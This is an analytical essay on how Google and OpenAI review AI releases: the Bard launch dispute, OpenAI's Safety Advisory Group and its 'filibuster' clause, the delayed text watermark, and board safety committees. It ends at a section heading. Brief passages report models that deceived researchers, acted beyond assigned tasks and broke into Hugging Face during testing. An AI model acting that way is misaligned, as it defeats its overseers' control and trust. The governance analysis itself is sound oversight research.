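Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA's technology, on 6 February 2023. Employees who tested it before release were often unimpressed. One called it "a pathological liar", and another said its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message from that month asking Google not to launch Bard.

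Two members of Gennai's team wrote the formal risk evaluation and submitted it in March. The New York Times, citing two people familiar with the process, reported that the reviewers recommended blocking the release because they believed that Bard, despite its safeguards, was not ready. The newspaper's sources said that Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said that she overruled the evaluation.

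Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and had added risks and harms to the document. In a statement to Bloomberg, she said the decision was not hers alone. She said she had sent the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business, who decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate, with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said it had limited the release because of these internal debates.

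Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, so at most three weeks passed between the evaluation and the release.

Both sides agree that Gennai changed the document and that Bard went ahead. They disagree about whether her changes made the risks look smaller or larger. Only the two versions of the document could settle this, and Google has not published them. Gennai's reply to the Times about the missing recommendation reads more like a justification than a denial. A former senior employee later repeated the allegation anonymously in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, but this adds little because the source may be one of the people who had already spoken to the newspapers.

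It matters whether the senior leaders knew that the reviewers wanted to stop the launch. If they knew, they heard the objection and rejected it, as a parent body is entitled to do. If they saw only a list of risks, they may have thought nobody on the review team opposed the release. In an assembly, a committee's chair cannot drop its recommendation from the report without the committee's agreement. Gennai was the reviewers' boss, and no published Google rule prevented her from dropping their recommendation without their agreement.

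### Who could end a review

De Freitas and Shazeer spent at least a year trying to get their chatbot released, and Google kept LaMDA from general use for another year after they left. After ChatGPT appeared, Google took about ten weeks to announce Bard and sixteen to release it. The reviewers and the AI Principles had not changed much in the meantime, but the executives now wanted to release a chatbot.

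The simple model of agenda control from the House predicts this. Discharge matters only when the parent body wants something that its committee is holding back. Until November 2022, Google's leaders did not want to release the chatbot, so they had no reason to hurry its reviewers. Once they did, they could set a faster track, lower the passing score and decide what to do with an unfavourable evaluation, all without giving notice or winning a recorded vote. Google had not even published a rule that executives could decide alone, as OpenAI later did.

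Nobody else at Google could do the same. De Freitas and Shazeer resigned because they could not overturn the executives' refusals to release their chatbot. The reviewers who wanted to stop Bard's launch could only submit their document to a manager who disagreed. Some of their colleagues had reason to keep quiet. One former employee told Bloomberg that managers had discouraged work on fairness to the point that it affected the employee's performance review. The responsible AI team had also lost at least three people in the January 2023 layoffs, including its head of governance and programs.

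The timing of Google's change of mind suggests that competition was the main reason for it, and the executives who weighed the arguments for release were also the ones worried about losing to Microsoft. Those arguments may still have been right, and a good review would have considered them. Once millions of people were using ChatGPT, a second chatbot with similar faults added less risk than the first would have. Google also said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, and some employees thought Bard was safer than its competitors. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the chatbot, told Bloomberg that he saw some positive changes coming out of the code red.

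Microsoft acted similarly. Its panel had spent two years on voice software, but the company launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023 even though ethicists and other employees had warned in writing the previous year that such a product could spread disinformation. In March it laid off the remaining members of the ethics team that had worked with the Bing group. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

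A rule that merely allowed Google's executives to discharge their reviewers would have changed nothing, because the executives already had that power. Google lacked a way for anyone below them to appeal a refusal or to make sure that an unwelcome recommendation reached the people deciding.

### The bodies that review models now

In January 2024, Wired reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* that Gennai's team had lost its leader and that Google was restructuring it. A spokesperson said the team's work would continue.

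Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) names two newer bodies. The Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, approves model releases. The report does not list its members. Separate forums review applications built on the models. The AGI Futures Council consists of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It advises Alphabet's board and Google's management on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). As described, the council does not approve or block particular releases.

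Neither name appears in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the laboratory's rules for severe risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the framework names no other council. Google DeepMind published this edition, version 3.1, on 17 April 2026, and it was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous*. If a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds, Google can release it outside the company only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The same rule applies to high-risk uses inside the company when the threshold concerns AI research or loss of human control.

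The default is therefore to delay releasing a dangerous model, which is safer than the reverse. The governance function can exempt small releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, from the full assessment of the model's capabilities. Google's written criteria for judging the remaining risk of misuse now also allow it to consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, which was the best argument for releasing Bard after ChatGPT.

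Google DeepMind's previous *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had no separate section on governance. The new edition has a three-sentence section, which mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" but doesn't specify who can escalate a question, or to whom. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, reasonably called the section thin. The framework requires Google to review the document at least once a year, but it sets no deadline for a decision on a model and gives employees who disagree with a decision no way to appeal.

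Google still holds models back. On 30 September 2026 it said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The Launch Review forum presumably had to approve that arrangement, but neither the framework nor the progress report sets a deadline for the forum to reconsider such a restriction.

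## OpenAI's internal reviewers: the Deployment Safety Board and the Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's published rules let its chief executive decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of company leaders that OpenAI set up in December 2023 to review safety. Google never published a rule on when its executives could overrule their safety reviewers. In the GPT-4 period, OpenAI also shared a Deployment Safety Board (DSB) with Microsoft, which reviewed models before release. The known complaints about the DSB are that models were released without its review, not that it stalled decisions.

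### Two disputes about the Deployment Safety Board

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India, months before OpenAI announced the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that he had heard the DSB had not approved the test. Microsoft first denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged small tests with an early version and said the DSB had approved them only afterwards.

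The other dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version that OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to a 2025 Wall Street Journal piece by Keach Hagey, chief executive Sam Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need to go to the DSB. Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that.

The DSB came up again in May 2026 at the trial of Musk v. Altman, in which Elon Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the organisation's charitable purpose. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on preparing for more advanced AI, testified about the Indian release. She did not think the model had been very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to get into the habit of following its safety process before its models became more powerful. Tasha McCauley, a director until the board briefly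 dismissed Altman in 2023, testified that the directors could not rely on what he told them. Altman defended his honesty when he testified, and OpenAI denied that it had neglected safety. Musk lost because the jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle what happened at the DSB.

Microsoft's acknowledgement makes the Indian case fairly solid, although the tests were small and Microsoft ran them. The GPT-4 Turbo case rests on accounts of private conversations, and Altman may have misunderstood a lawyer. Either way, a discharge rule would not have helped, because it can only take a question away from a committee that has received it. The DSB needed a rule about who decides whether a model requires review, and a way to find out when someone had bypassed its review.

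### How a model reaches the Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI set up the SAG in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI rules. In October 2023, the company had announced a separate Preparedness team to study catastrophic risks. The current rules are in the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it published on 15 April that year.

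The framework deals only with very large harms, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three abilities that could lead to them, in biology and chemistry, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two danger thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development.

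A review goes like this:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The SAG reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or recommend a "deep dive", meaning slower and more expensive tests.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also considers a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could happen, what protections exist and how much risk remains.
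4. The SAG recommends release, asks for more evaluation of the safeguards, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

These rules cover every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and significant changes to existing models. If it is unclear whether a model needs review, the SAG decides. That would have helped in the argument over GPT-4 Turbo, because it would no longer have mattered what the legal department had or had not said. But the SAG can only decide if somebody tells it that there is a doubt.

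The leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or that designated person, also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and the leadership can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs to make. If the SAG had nine members (OpenAI gives no number) and eight opposed a release, a chair who supported it could still recommend it on the SAG's behalf. In an ordinary committee, the eight would outvote the chair, who would have to report their view.

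### The filibuster clause

Appendix B of the framework lists the SAG's responsibilities. The last item limits them by allowing OpenAI's leadership to make decisions without the SAG's participation, so the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". In the US Senate, a filibuster is a speech, or the threat of one, long enough to keep a proposal from a vote.

In parliamentary terms, this gives the chief executive a power of discharge. If the SAG is still studying a model, he can take the question back and decide it himself. Unlike a member of an ordinary society, he needs no votes, and Appendix B does not require him to give notice or wait.

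The wording covers more than discharge, though. A decision made "without the SAG's participation" could also be a decision about a model that the SAG never saw, which would be a bypass. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI makes the SAG responsible for reviewing every release within its scope. Both provisions could hold if the SAG must receive every model but the chief executive need not wait for its answer. OpenAI does not say this explicitly, and a company in a hurry would have a reason to prefer the reading that allows a bypass.

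The SAG's members have no equivalent power. If all nine of our imaginary members thought the chief executive was ignoring their recommendation, they would have no meeting to raise it in and no motion to make. They could complain through OpenAI's policy for raising concerns, or hope that the board committee above them noticed. The full board can reverse the chief executive's decision, but the framework does not give the SAG a right to demand that the board consider a reversal.

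There is a decent case for the clause. If the advisers could always ask for one more test, they would in effect have a veto, although OpenAI set the group up only to advise. The chief executive, not the advisers, answers to the board for the decision. Speed can also protect people. If a released model turns out to be helping somebody make a weapon, the chief executive should be able to withdraw it before the SAG meets.

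That argument is much stronger for a decision to withdraw or restrict a model than for a decision to release one. Delaying a release is itself a protection, and the clause lets the chief executive end that delay just as easily. He is still bound by the framework's promise not to release a model at the High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But Appendix B also makes him responsible for accepting any remaining risk, so in the first instance he judges whether he has kept the promise.

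The agenda-control model from the House gives a rough idea of when the clause would matter. House members can want a bill and still not sign a petition because signing would hurt them in some way. OpenAI's chief executive chose the SAG's members and needs nobody's signature to overrule them, but he would face a reaction from the staff, the board and the public if they found out. So the clause would matter most when he badly wants a release that his own appointees oppose and few people would learn of the disagreement.

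### Where a question can still wait

The SAG can still be slow. The framework sets no deadline for the SAG's recommendation, for a deep dive or for further evaluation of the safeguards. A deep dive may involve outside experts trying to misuse the model or laboratory studies of whether it helps people with biological work, and the SAG can ask for any other activity it thinks necessary. OpenAI tells the group to keep the actions it recommends "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", but this advice concerns the size of a request and sets no time limit.

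The SAG has no deadline, but on paper it otherwise looks like a committee that is supposed to study things. It receives a written question in the Capabilities Report, it can seek independent expert opinions, and the leadership is responsible for providing resources. It reports to the chief executive, who will notice if no report arrives because he is waiting to release a product, and who can end the wait whenever he likes. The lack of a deadline is therefore weak evidence of an intention to stall.

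Critics have worried more about haste than delay. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. No published evidence shows the SAG delaying a model because a report was missing.

The harder cases arise when the SAG or the staff want a change and the leadership does not. The table compares these cases with an ordinary release review.

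| What is waiting | What happens in the meantime | Who can end the wait |
|---|---|---|
| The SAG's recommendation on a new model at the High threshold | OpenAI does not release the model | The chief executive, at any time |
| Extra tests that the SAG has requested before release | OpenAI does not release the model | The chief executive, at any time |
| The SAG's proposal for a long-term investment in safety | OpenAI carries on as before | The chief executive, or the board if it steps in |
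| Evidence that the safeguards on a released model are failing | The framework does not require OpenAI to withdraw the model | The chief executive, or the board if it steps in |

The chief executive can stop the delays in the first two rows, which protect the public, and by doing nothing he can prolong the delays in the last two, which may harm it. For example, OpenAI promises that if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it sets no deadline for finishing the review. An executive who did not want to interrupt a popular product could ask for more checks indefinitely, and the filibuster clause would not prevent this because it restrains only the SAG.

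The framework does have a fast track for severe risks that develop quickly. OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the SAG's chair should coordinate with the leadership on an immediate response. This is close to the opposite of Google's "green lane", which was meant to get products approved sooner. But the framework does not specify how many hours or days the fast track should take, or which employees can start it.

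### What employees can find out

OpenAI promises to document the reports the SAG receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Any employee who asks should receive a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation on capabilities and safeguards, except where the information is highly sensitive.

This is an improvement on what Google's reviewers had in 2023, when two of them and their manager disagreed over what had happened to their recommendation about Bard. If OpenAI employees read that the SAG had advised against a release and then saw it go ahead, they would know that the leadership had overruled the SAG, and that might make a chief executive more reluctant to overrule it.

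The right has gaps. An employee has to know there is something to ask about, and OpenAI does not promise to answer by any deadline, so the summary could arrive after the release. If the chief executive decides before the SAG has made a recommendation, there may be nothing to summarise. If the chair has overridden the other members, the framework does not guarantee that the summary will record their dissent.

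Employees can also report possible violations of the framework, or concerns about how OpenAI is applying it, and the company promises to track and investigate these reports. But the framework lets the chief executive release a model over the SAG's objection, so OpenAI may correctly tell an employee who reports such a decision that nobody broke the rules.

The public is promised less information. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its evaluations and its reasons for releasing the model, with redactions where necessary. It does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation or to disclose when the chief executive has rejected it.

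### Did the clause survive 2026?

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to show how it complies with newer laws in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for more on release decisions, so the filibuster clause was still there in May.

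The new rules require OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. The SAG's recommendations inform this justification. An employee who could see it could use those conditions to test whether the company should reconsider a decision, instead of having to argue the whole question again.

The document also requires OpenAI to decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, assess the framework at least once a year, and publish material changes to it within 30 days. But it sets no deadline for the SAG to finish a review or for the leadership to answer the SAG's recommendation. The SAG may propose changes to the document, but so may several executives, and the legal department oversees the process.

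In August the dispute moved to the Preparedness team, which supplies the SAG with evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among other teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report on the technology site The Next Web and quoted OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

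The two sides seem to agree that senior staff in separate areas now handle separate risks, but to disagree about whether that still counts as a team. For the SAG, it matters in practice whether somebody still puts the evidence together. A model whose hacking and deception abilities are each slightly worrying may be very worrying when the two are combined, and specialists who each write up their own area could miss this. Jain's position lets one person see all the evidence, but it also means that the evidence passes through one manager.

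On 18 August OpenAI announced broader changes, after one of its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and another, Astra, showed signs of reaching the Critical threshold for hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite of a framework that mostly dated from December 2023. OpenAI used milder language in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), promising to "evolve" the framework. It had already paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

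The same post contains a rule far better designed against delay than anything in Appendix B. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Missing the deadline therefore leads to the safer outcome, without anyone having to win an argument for it. A release review is much more complicated and would need longer than 30 minutes, but OpenAI could use the same design with a longer limit.

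By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the existing Preparedness Framework, although in April 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable. The existing framework also required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical threshold until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI described stronger safeguards in its August and September posts, and released GPT-6 Astra in September.

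OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

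At present, a training run can continue unless somebody decides to stop it. If OpenAI makes that a firm requirement, a run would stop unless somebody had made the case for continuing. A slow reviewer would then delay the training itself, rather than just the objection to it. Because an idle cluster of chips is very expensive, executives would quickly feel the delay and have a strong reason to use whatever power of discharge they had.

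OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The controls on research include training without an internet connection and a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

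The review before staff use is important because employees can use a powerful model for months before its release, so a committee that reviews only releases may act too late. Requiring this review also makes a bypass easier to recognise, because a model in use that has not passed it has skipped a step. The requirement does less to prevent delays or overrides, because it sets when the review must happen but not how long it can take or who can overrule the reviewers.

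OpenAI does not seem to have replaced the clause. Its newsroom page *Safety* lists the safety publications from 7 October to 9 November 2026, which include a new edition of its rules for model behaviour but no new Preparedness Framework. Unless a replacement appeared unnoticed outside that period, Appendix B still governs release decisions, and the chief executive can still make them without the SAG.

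### The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. It expected the new model to be much better at working without human help. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

The concerns came from internal testing. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. In the company's public explanation, Jain said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go further than a user had asked without checking back, as reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

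Deception is not one of the three abilities that the Preparedness Framework tracks, but it can still matter under the framework. If a model reaches the High or Critical threshold in any tracked area, its safeguards must address the risk that the model itself misbehaves. One argument OpenAI can make for such a model is that it shows very few signs of deception. GPT-6 Astra was already at the Critical threshold for hacking. Its successor was presumably at least as capable, so the same requirement would have applied, and the test results would have made it very hard for OpenAI to argue that the model showed few signs of deception.

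The public accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI as a whole. Under Appendix B, it belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, acting on the SAG's recommendation if there was one. Jain may have made the decision, advised on it or only explained it. The decision would be good evidence of the SAG's influence if the chief executive accepted its objection to a valuable product, but not if he had reached the same view before it met.

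The case is still significant because OpenAI was releasing models very quickly and had a launch planned within weeks, yet gave it up because of what its own tests had found. The filibuster clause allowed the leadership to go ahead regardless of the SAG, but they did not. However, the company was under unusual scrutiny after the summer's incidents, so the decision is weaker evidence about what it would do in a quiet year with a competitor about to overtake it.

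OpenAI announced that its answer was no, so the hold was a decision rather than a way to leave the matter undecided. The hold also did not stop the rest of the product line, since OpenAI published safety information for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

The public first heard about the cancellation from a newspaper, before the planned release date. The Preparedness Framework would not have required OpenAI to announce it, because the framework promises disclosure only for major releases, not for models the company holds back. An employee could have asked for a summary of the tests and of any SAG recommendation. Outsiders had no such right, and without the Journal's report they might have noticed only that no new Astra came out in October.

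## OpenAI's unreleased text watermark

By about the summer of 2023, OpenAI had a working tool for marking ChatGPT's text so that a detector could later recognise it. The company did not start marking text until October 2026, and then by default only in the European Union. Unlike Google, which kept its chatbot LaMDA from the public, OpenAI sold ChatGPT throughout this period while holding back a protection.

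### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking at random from the likely candidates. A text watermark uses a secret key to bias those picks in a pattern that readers don't notice. Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's 2026 paper on its current watermark, textGrain, gave a simplified example to a Chinese science newspaper (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). In it, a model is completing the sentence "The weather today is very…" and is equally likely to choose "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all the keys, the two words are still equally likely. But anyone with the key knows which word it favours at each point and can count how often the text uses the favoured word.

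Suppose a passage contains 100 choices like this one. Unmarked text would match the key about 50 times, and fewer than one unmarked passage in a hundred would match it more than 62 times. Marked text would match about 70 times, so the detector can usually tell the two apart. Short passages are harder to test. With only ten choices, marked text would match about seven times, but about one unmarked passage in six would match at least that often by chance. Mathematics is also hard to test, because often only one next token is correct and the key has nothing to bias. Editing weakens the mark by replacing the favoured words.

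### Two years of debate

Most of what is known about the delay comes from a Wall Street Journal report of 4 August 2024, based on internal documents and people familiar with the project. According to the extract in OODA Loop's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, OpenAI had debated the tool for roughly two years, and it had been ready for about a year. One person told the Journal that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button."

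In January 2023, during that debate, OpenAI released a different detector for teachers (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023). It estimated whether text was AI-written from the writing itself, without a hidden mark. According to Digital Trends, it recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and OpenAI withdrew it later that year.

The watermark seemed far better. *OpenAI's unreleased ChatGPT detector*, a news digest from DeepLearning.AI, cites the Journal's figure that it was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector wrongly flagged human writing.

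OpenAI also surveyed the public, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes the results in a blog post, Willison (2024). In April 2023, people worldwide supported the idea of a detection tool by four to one. But in a separate survey of ChatGPT users that month, 69% thought that such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

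Staff disagreed about what to do. Supporters could point to a test that found no loss in the quality of ChatGPT's writing. BGR's *OpenAI has a tool that can tell if you use ChatGPT* (2024) mentions this test and a dispute over who should get the detector. The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* describes a company torn between acting responsibly and protecting its revenue. Some employees suggested looking for methods less controversial with users, although nobody had yet shown that these worked.

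On the day of the Journal's report, OpenAI updated its earlier post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), to confirm that it had developed a text watermark "that we continue to consider as we research alternatives". A spokesperson described this to TechCrunch as a "deliberate approach" (Ha, 2024, *OpenAI says it's taking a 'deliberate approach' to releasing tools*). After two years, OpenAI had still not decided whether to release the watermark or drop it.

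### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

The August 2024 update gave two main reasons. One was that the watermark was easy to evade. It survived light paraphrasing, but a user could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. A user could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words, and then delete the characters.

This is a good argument against relying on a watermark to catch propagandists, who will work to remove it, but a weaker one against using it to catch students who paste in essays unchanged. OpenAI had also been willing to release the January 2023 detector, which missed about three quarters of AI-written text even when nobody was trying to fool it, though withdrawing that tool may have made the company more cautious.

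The second reason was that a watermark might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write. Even a perfect detector could cause this harm by exposing someone who had only wanted help with grammar. But the harm depends on who can use the detector and what they do with the result. OpenAI could have marked the text and given the detector to a few researchers, as it did in 2026.

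OpenAI also worried about false positives. Even a low error rate produces many false accusations if enough people use the tool. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 100 of every 10,000 unmarked essays.

The update did not mention the risk of losing users, which the company had measured in its own survey. A possible drop in use among nearly 30% of customers would worry any company, even though people often don't do what they tell a survey they will, and using ChatGPT less is not the same as leaving it. Willison argued that a watermark on one company's model would be ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, since anyone determined to cheat could switch to another model. The Batch, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, had also blamed financial incentives for the slow adoption of watermarks.

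The survey asked what users would do if a rival had no watermark. No company could make its rivals use watermarks, but a law that applied to all AI companies could.

### Whether OpenAI buried the question

The evidence for the delay includes OpenAI's own update as well as anonymous sources. The reason for the delay is less certain, because OpenAI had both honest grounds for caution and a commercial motive to wait, as Google did with LaMDA.

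The evidence on the four signs of burial is mixed. The question was clear, since the tool was finished and OpenAI only had to decide whether to turn it on. But the published accounts mention no written referral and no deadline for an answer. The update also set no deadline and gave no standard for how good an alternative had to be for OpenAI to choose it over the watermark, so the search for alternatives could continue indefinitely.

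By August 2024 OpenAI had a working tool, two surveys and a test of writing quality, so the project had more resources than many committees get. It seems to have lacked a person with a duty to report back with an answer, and a body that would notice if none came.

The published accounts describe only an internal debate and mention no formal committee. A committee may have been involved without being reported, but the watermark decision did not clearly fall to either of OpenAI's known review bodies. The Deployment Safety Board reviewed new models, and the Safety Advisory Group deals with catastrophic risks, which are far more severe than student cheating.

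On the available evidence, a safety measure can stall for years without any committee holding it. This may be worse for the measure's supporters than a slow committee, because a debate among senior staff has no official members they can ask for a report and no deadline they can enforce.

Delay also favored the watermark's opponents. ChatGPT stayed on sale without the watermark while the decision was pending, so they didn't have to win the argument. Waiting did OpenAI almost no harm, at least until the newspapers found out, and spared it the risk of losing users. Most of the harm fell on teachers. If OpenAI had been unable to sell ChatGPT until it decided, it would surely have decided much sooner.

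### The European deadline

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, three days before the Journal's report. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The duty covers text as well as images, audio and video. Information Age notes an exception for very short text.

Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the duty applied from 2 August 2026, but systems already on the EU market had a grace period until 2 December. A company that fails to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On the day the grace period ended, the Polish report *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (iMagazine, 2026) again listed text among the outputs that companies must mark.

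A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies more detail on how to comply. According to Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content*, it calls for machine-readable marks "where technically feasible". A reluctant company could try to claim that marking isn't feasible, particularly for text. In May, a study for the European Commission (2026) had called existing techniques for marking text promising, though with reservations.

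OpenAI backed the code in June 2026. In August, its help page still described marking text as only a goal. On 5 October, OpenAI announced textGrain in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, presenting it as a response to the AI Act. This was a little over three years after the earlier tool was reportedly ready and about eight weeks before the grace period ended. OpenAI promised to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU "over the coming weeks", but does not seem to have announced whether it finished by 2 December.

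OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) covers its marking of images and audio, which makes a useful comparison.

| Output | When OpenAI adopted its current invisible watermark | Where it applies by default | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | May 2026 | No regional limit announced | Anyone |
| Audio | July 2026 | No regional limit announced | Anyone |
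| Text | October 2026 | The EU | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Business customers who use OpenAI's API can turn on text watermarks anywhere in the world, but only for some models, and the setting is off by default. OpenAI says starting in one region gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

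Better technology may have ended the wait, with the law arriving at the same time by coincidence. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested. textGrain also limits how much the watermark reduces variation in the model's wording, whereas under some earlier methods the key and the preceding words completely determined the next word. OpenAI found no meaningful loss of performance when it tested the watermark on its Astra model.

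But editing the text could still defeat the watermark. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words) on psychology, and in about 80% of passages half that length. In a test on 400-token passages, 樊 reports, detection fell from 92% to 66% when OpenAI replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when it replaced a quarter. In 2024 OpenAI had given easy evasion as a reason to keep considering whether to release a watermark. In 2026, in the one place where the law required a watermark, it released one with much the same weakness.

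The law therefore seems to have been decisive in Europe. It reversed the default of waiting, because after 2 December OpenAI risked a fine for every further month of discussion. It also partly addressed the worry about rivals, because they had to mark their text too. Google already marked most of its AI-written text with its SynthID system, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would use a version of SynthID for Claude.

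California's AI Transparency Act would not have forced the same decision, because it does not cover text. It requires large providers to mark images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. The state passed it in 2024 as SB 942, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its starting date to 2 August 2026, the day the European duty began.

Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, points out that OpenAI has not publicly decided whether textGrain will become the default worldwide. The AI Act made OpenAI mark text in the EU, but an ordinary teacher there still can't check a suspicious essay, because OpenAI has kept the text detector off the public web. By 2024, OpenAI's staff were divided over who should get the detector, and the company has so far withheld it from most people.

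## OpenAI's board committee on safety

In May 2024, while the decision about OpenAI's text watermark was still pending, the company's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). No committee was clearly responsible for that decision, but the SSC could have asked for an answer. It now consists entirely of directors. They supervise the chief executive and he can't dismiss them, so the SSC is much more like a committee of an assembly than the SAG is.

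### From advisory panel to board committee

OpenAI's board formed the SSC on 28 May 2024, when the company had just begun training its next major model. According to OpenAI (2024), the directors first appointed to it were Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, became a member in June.

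The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. By parliamentary standards this was a good referral, with a defined subject, a deadline and a parent body waiting for the report. The weakness was the membership, because Altman ran the company whose processes the committee was reviewing and the five employees on it worked for him.

The 90 days ended on 26 August. On 16 September, after the full board had reviewed the recommendations, OpenAI published them in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). One was to make the SSC independent. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. The employees were no longer members, and neither was Altman (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*).

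OpenAI's leaders would brief the new committee on the safety tests of each major model, and the committee could delay a release until its concerns were addressed. But OpenAI described the committee as overseeing launches "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release by itself.

### What the attorneys general secured
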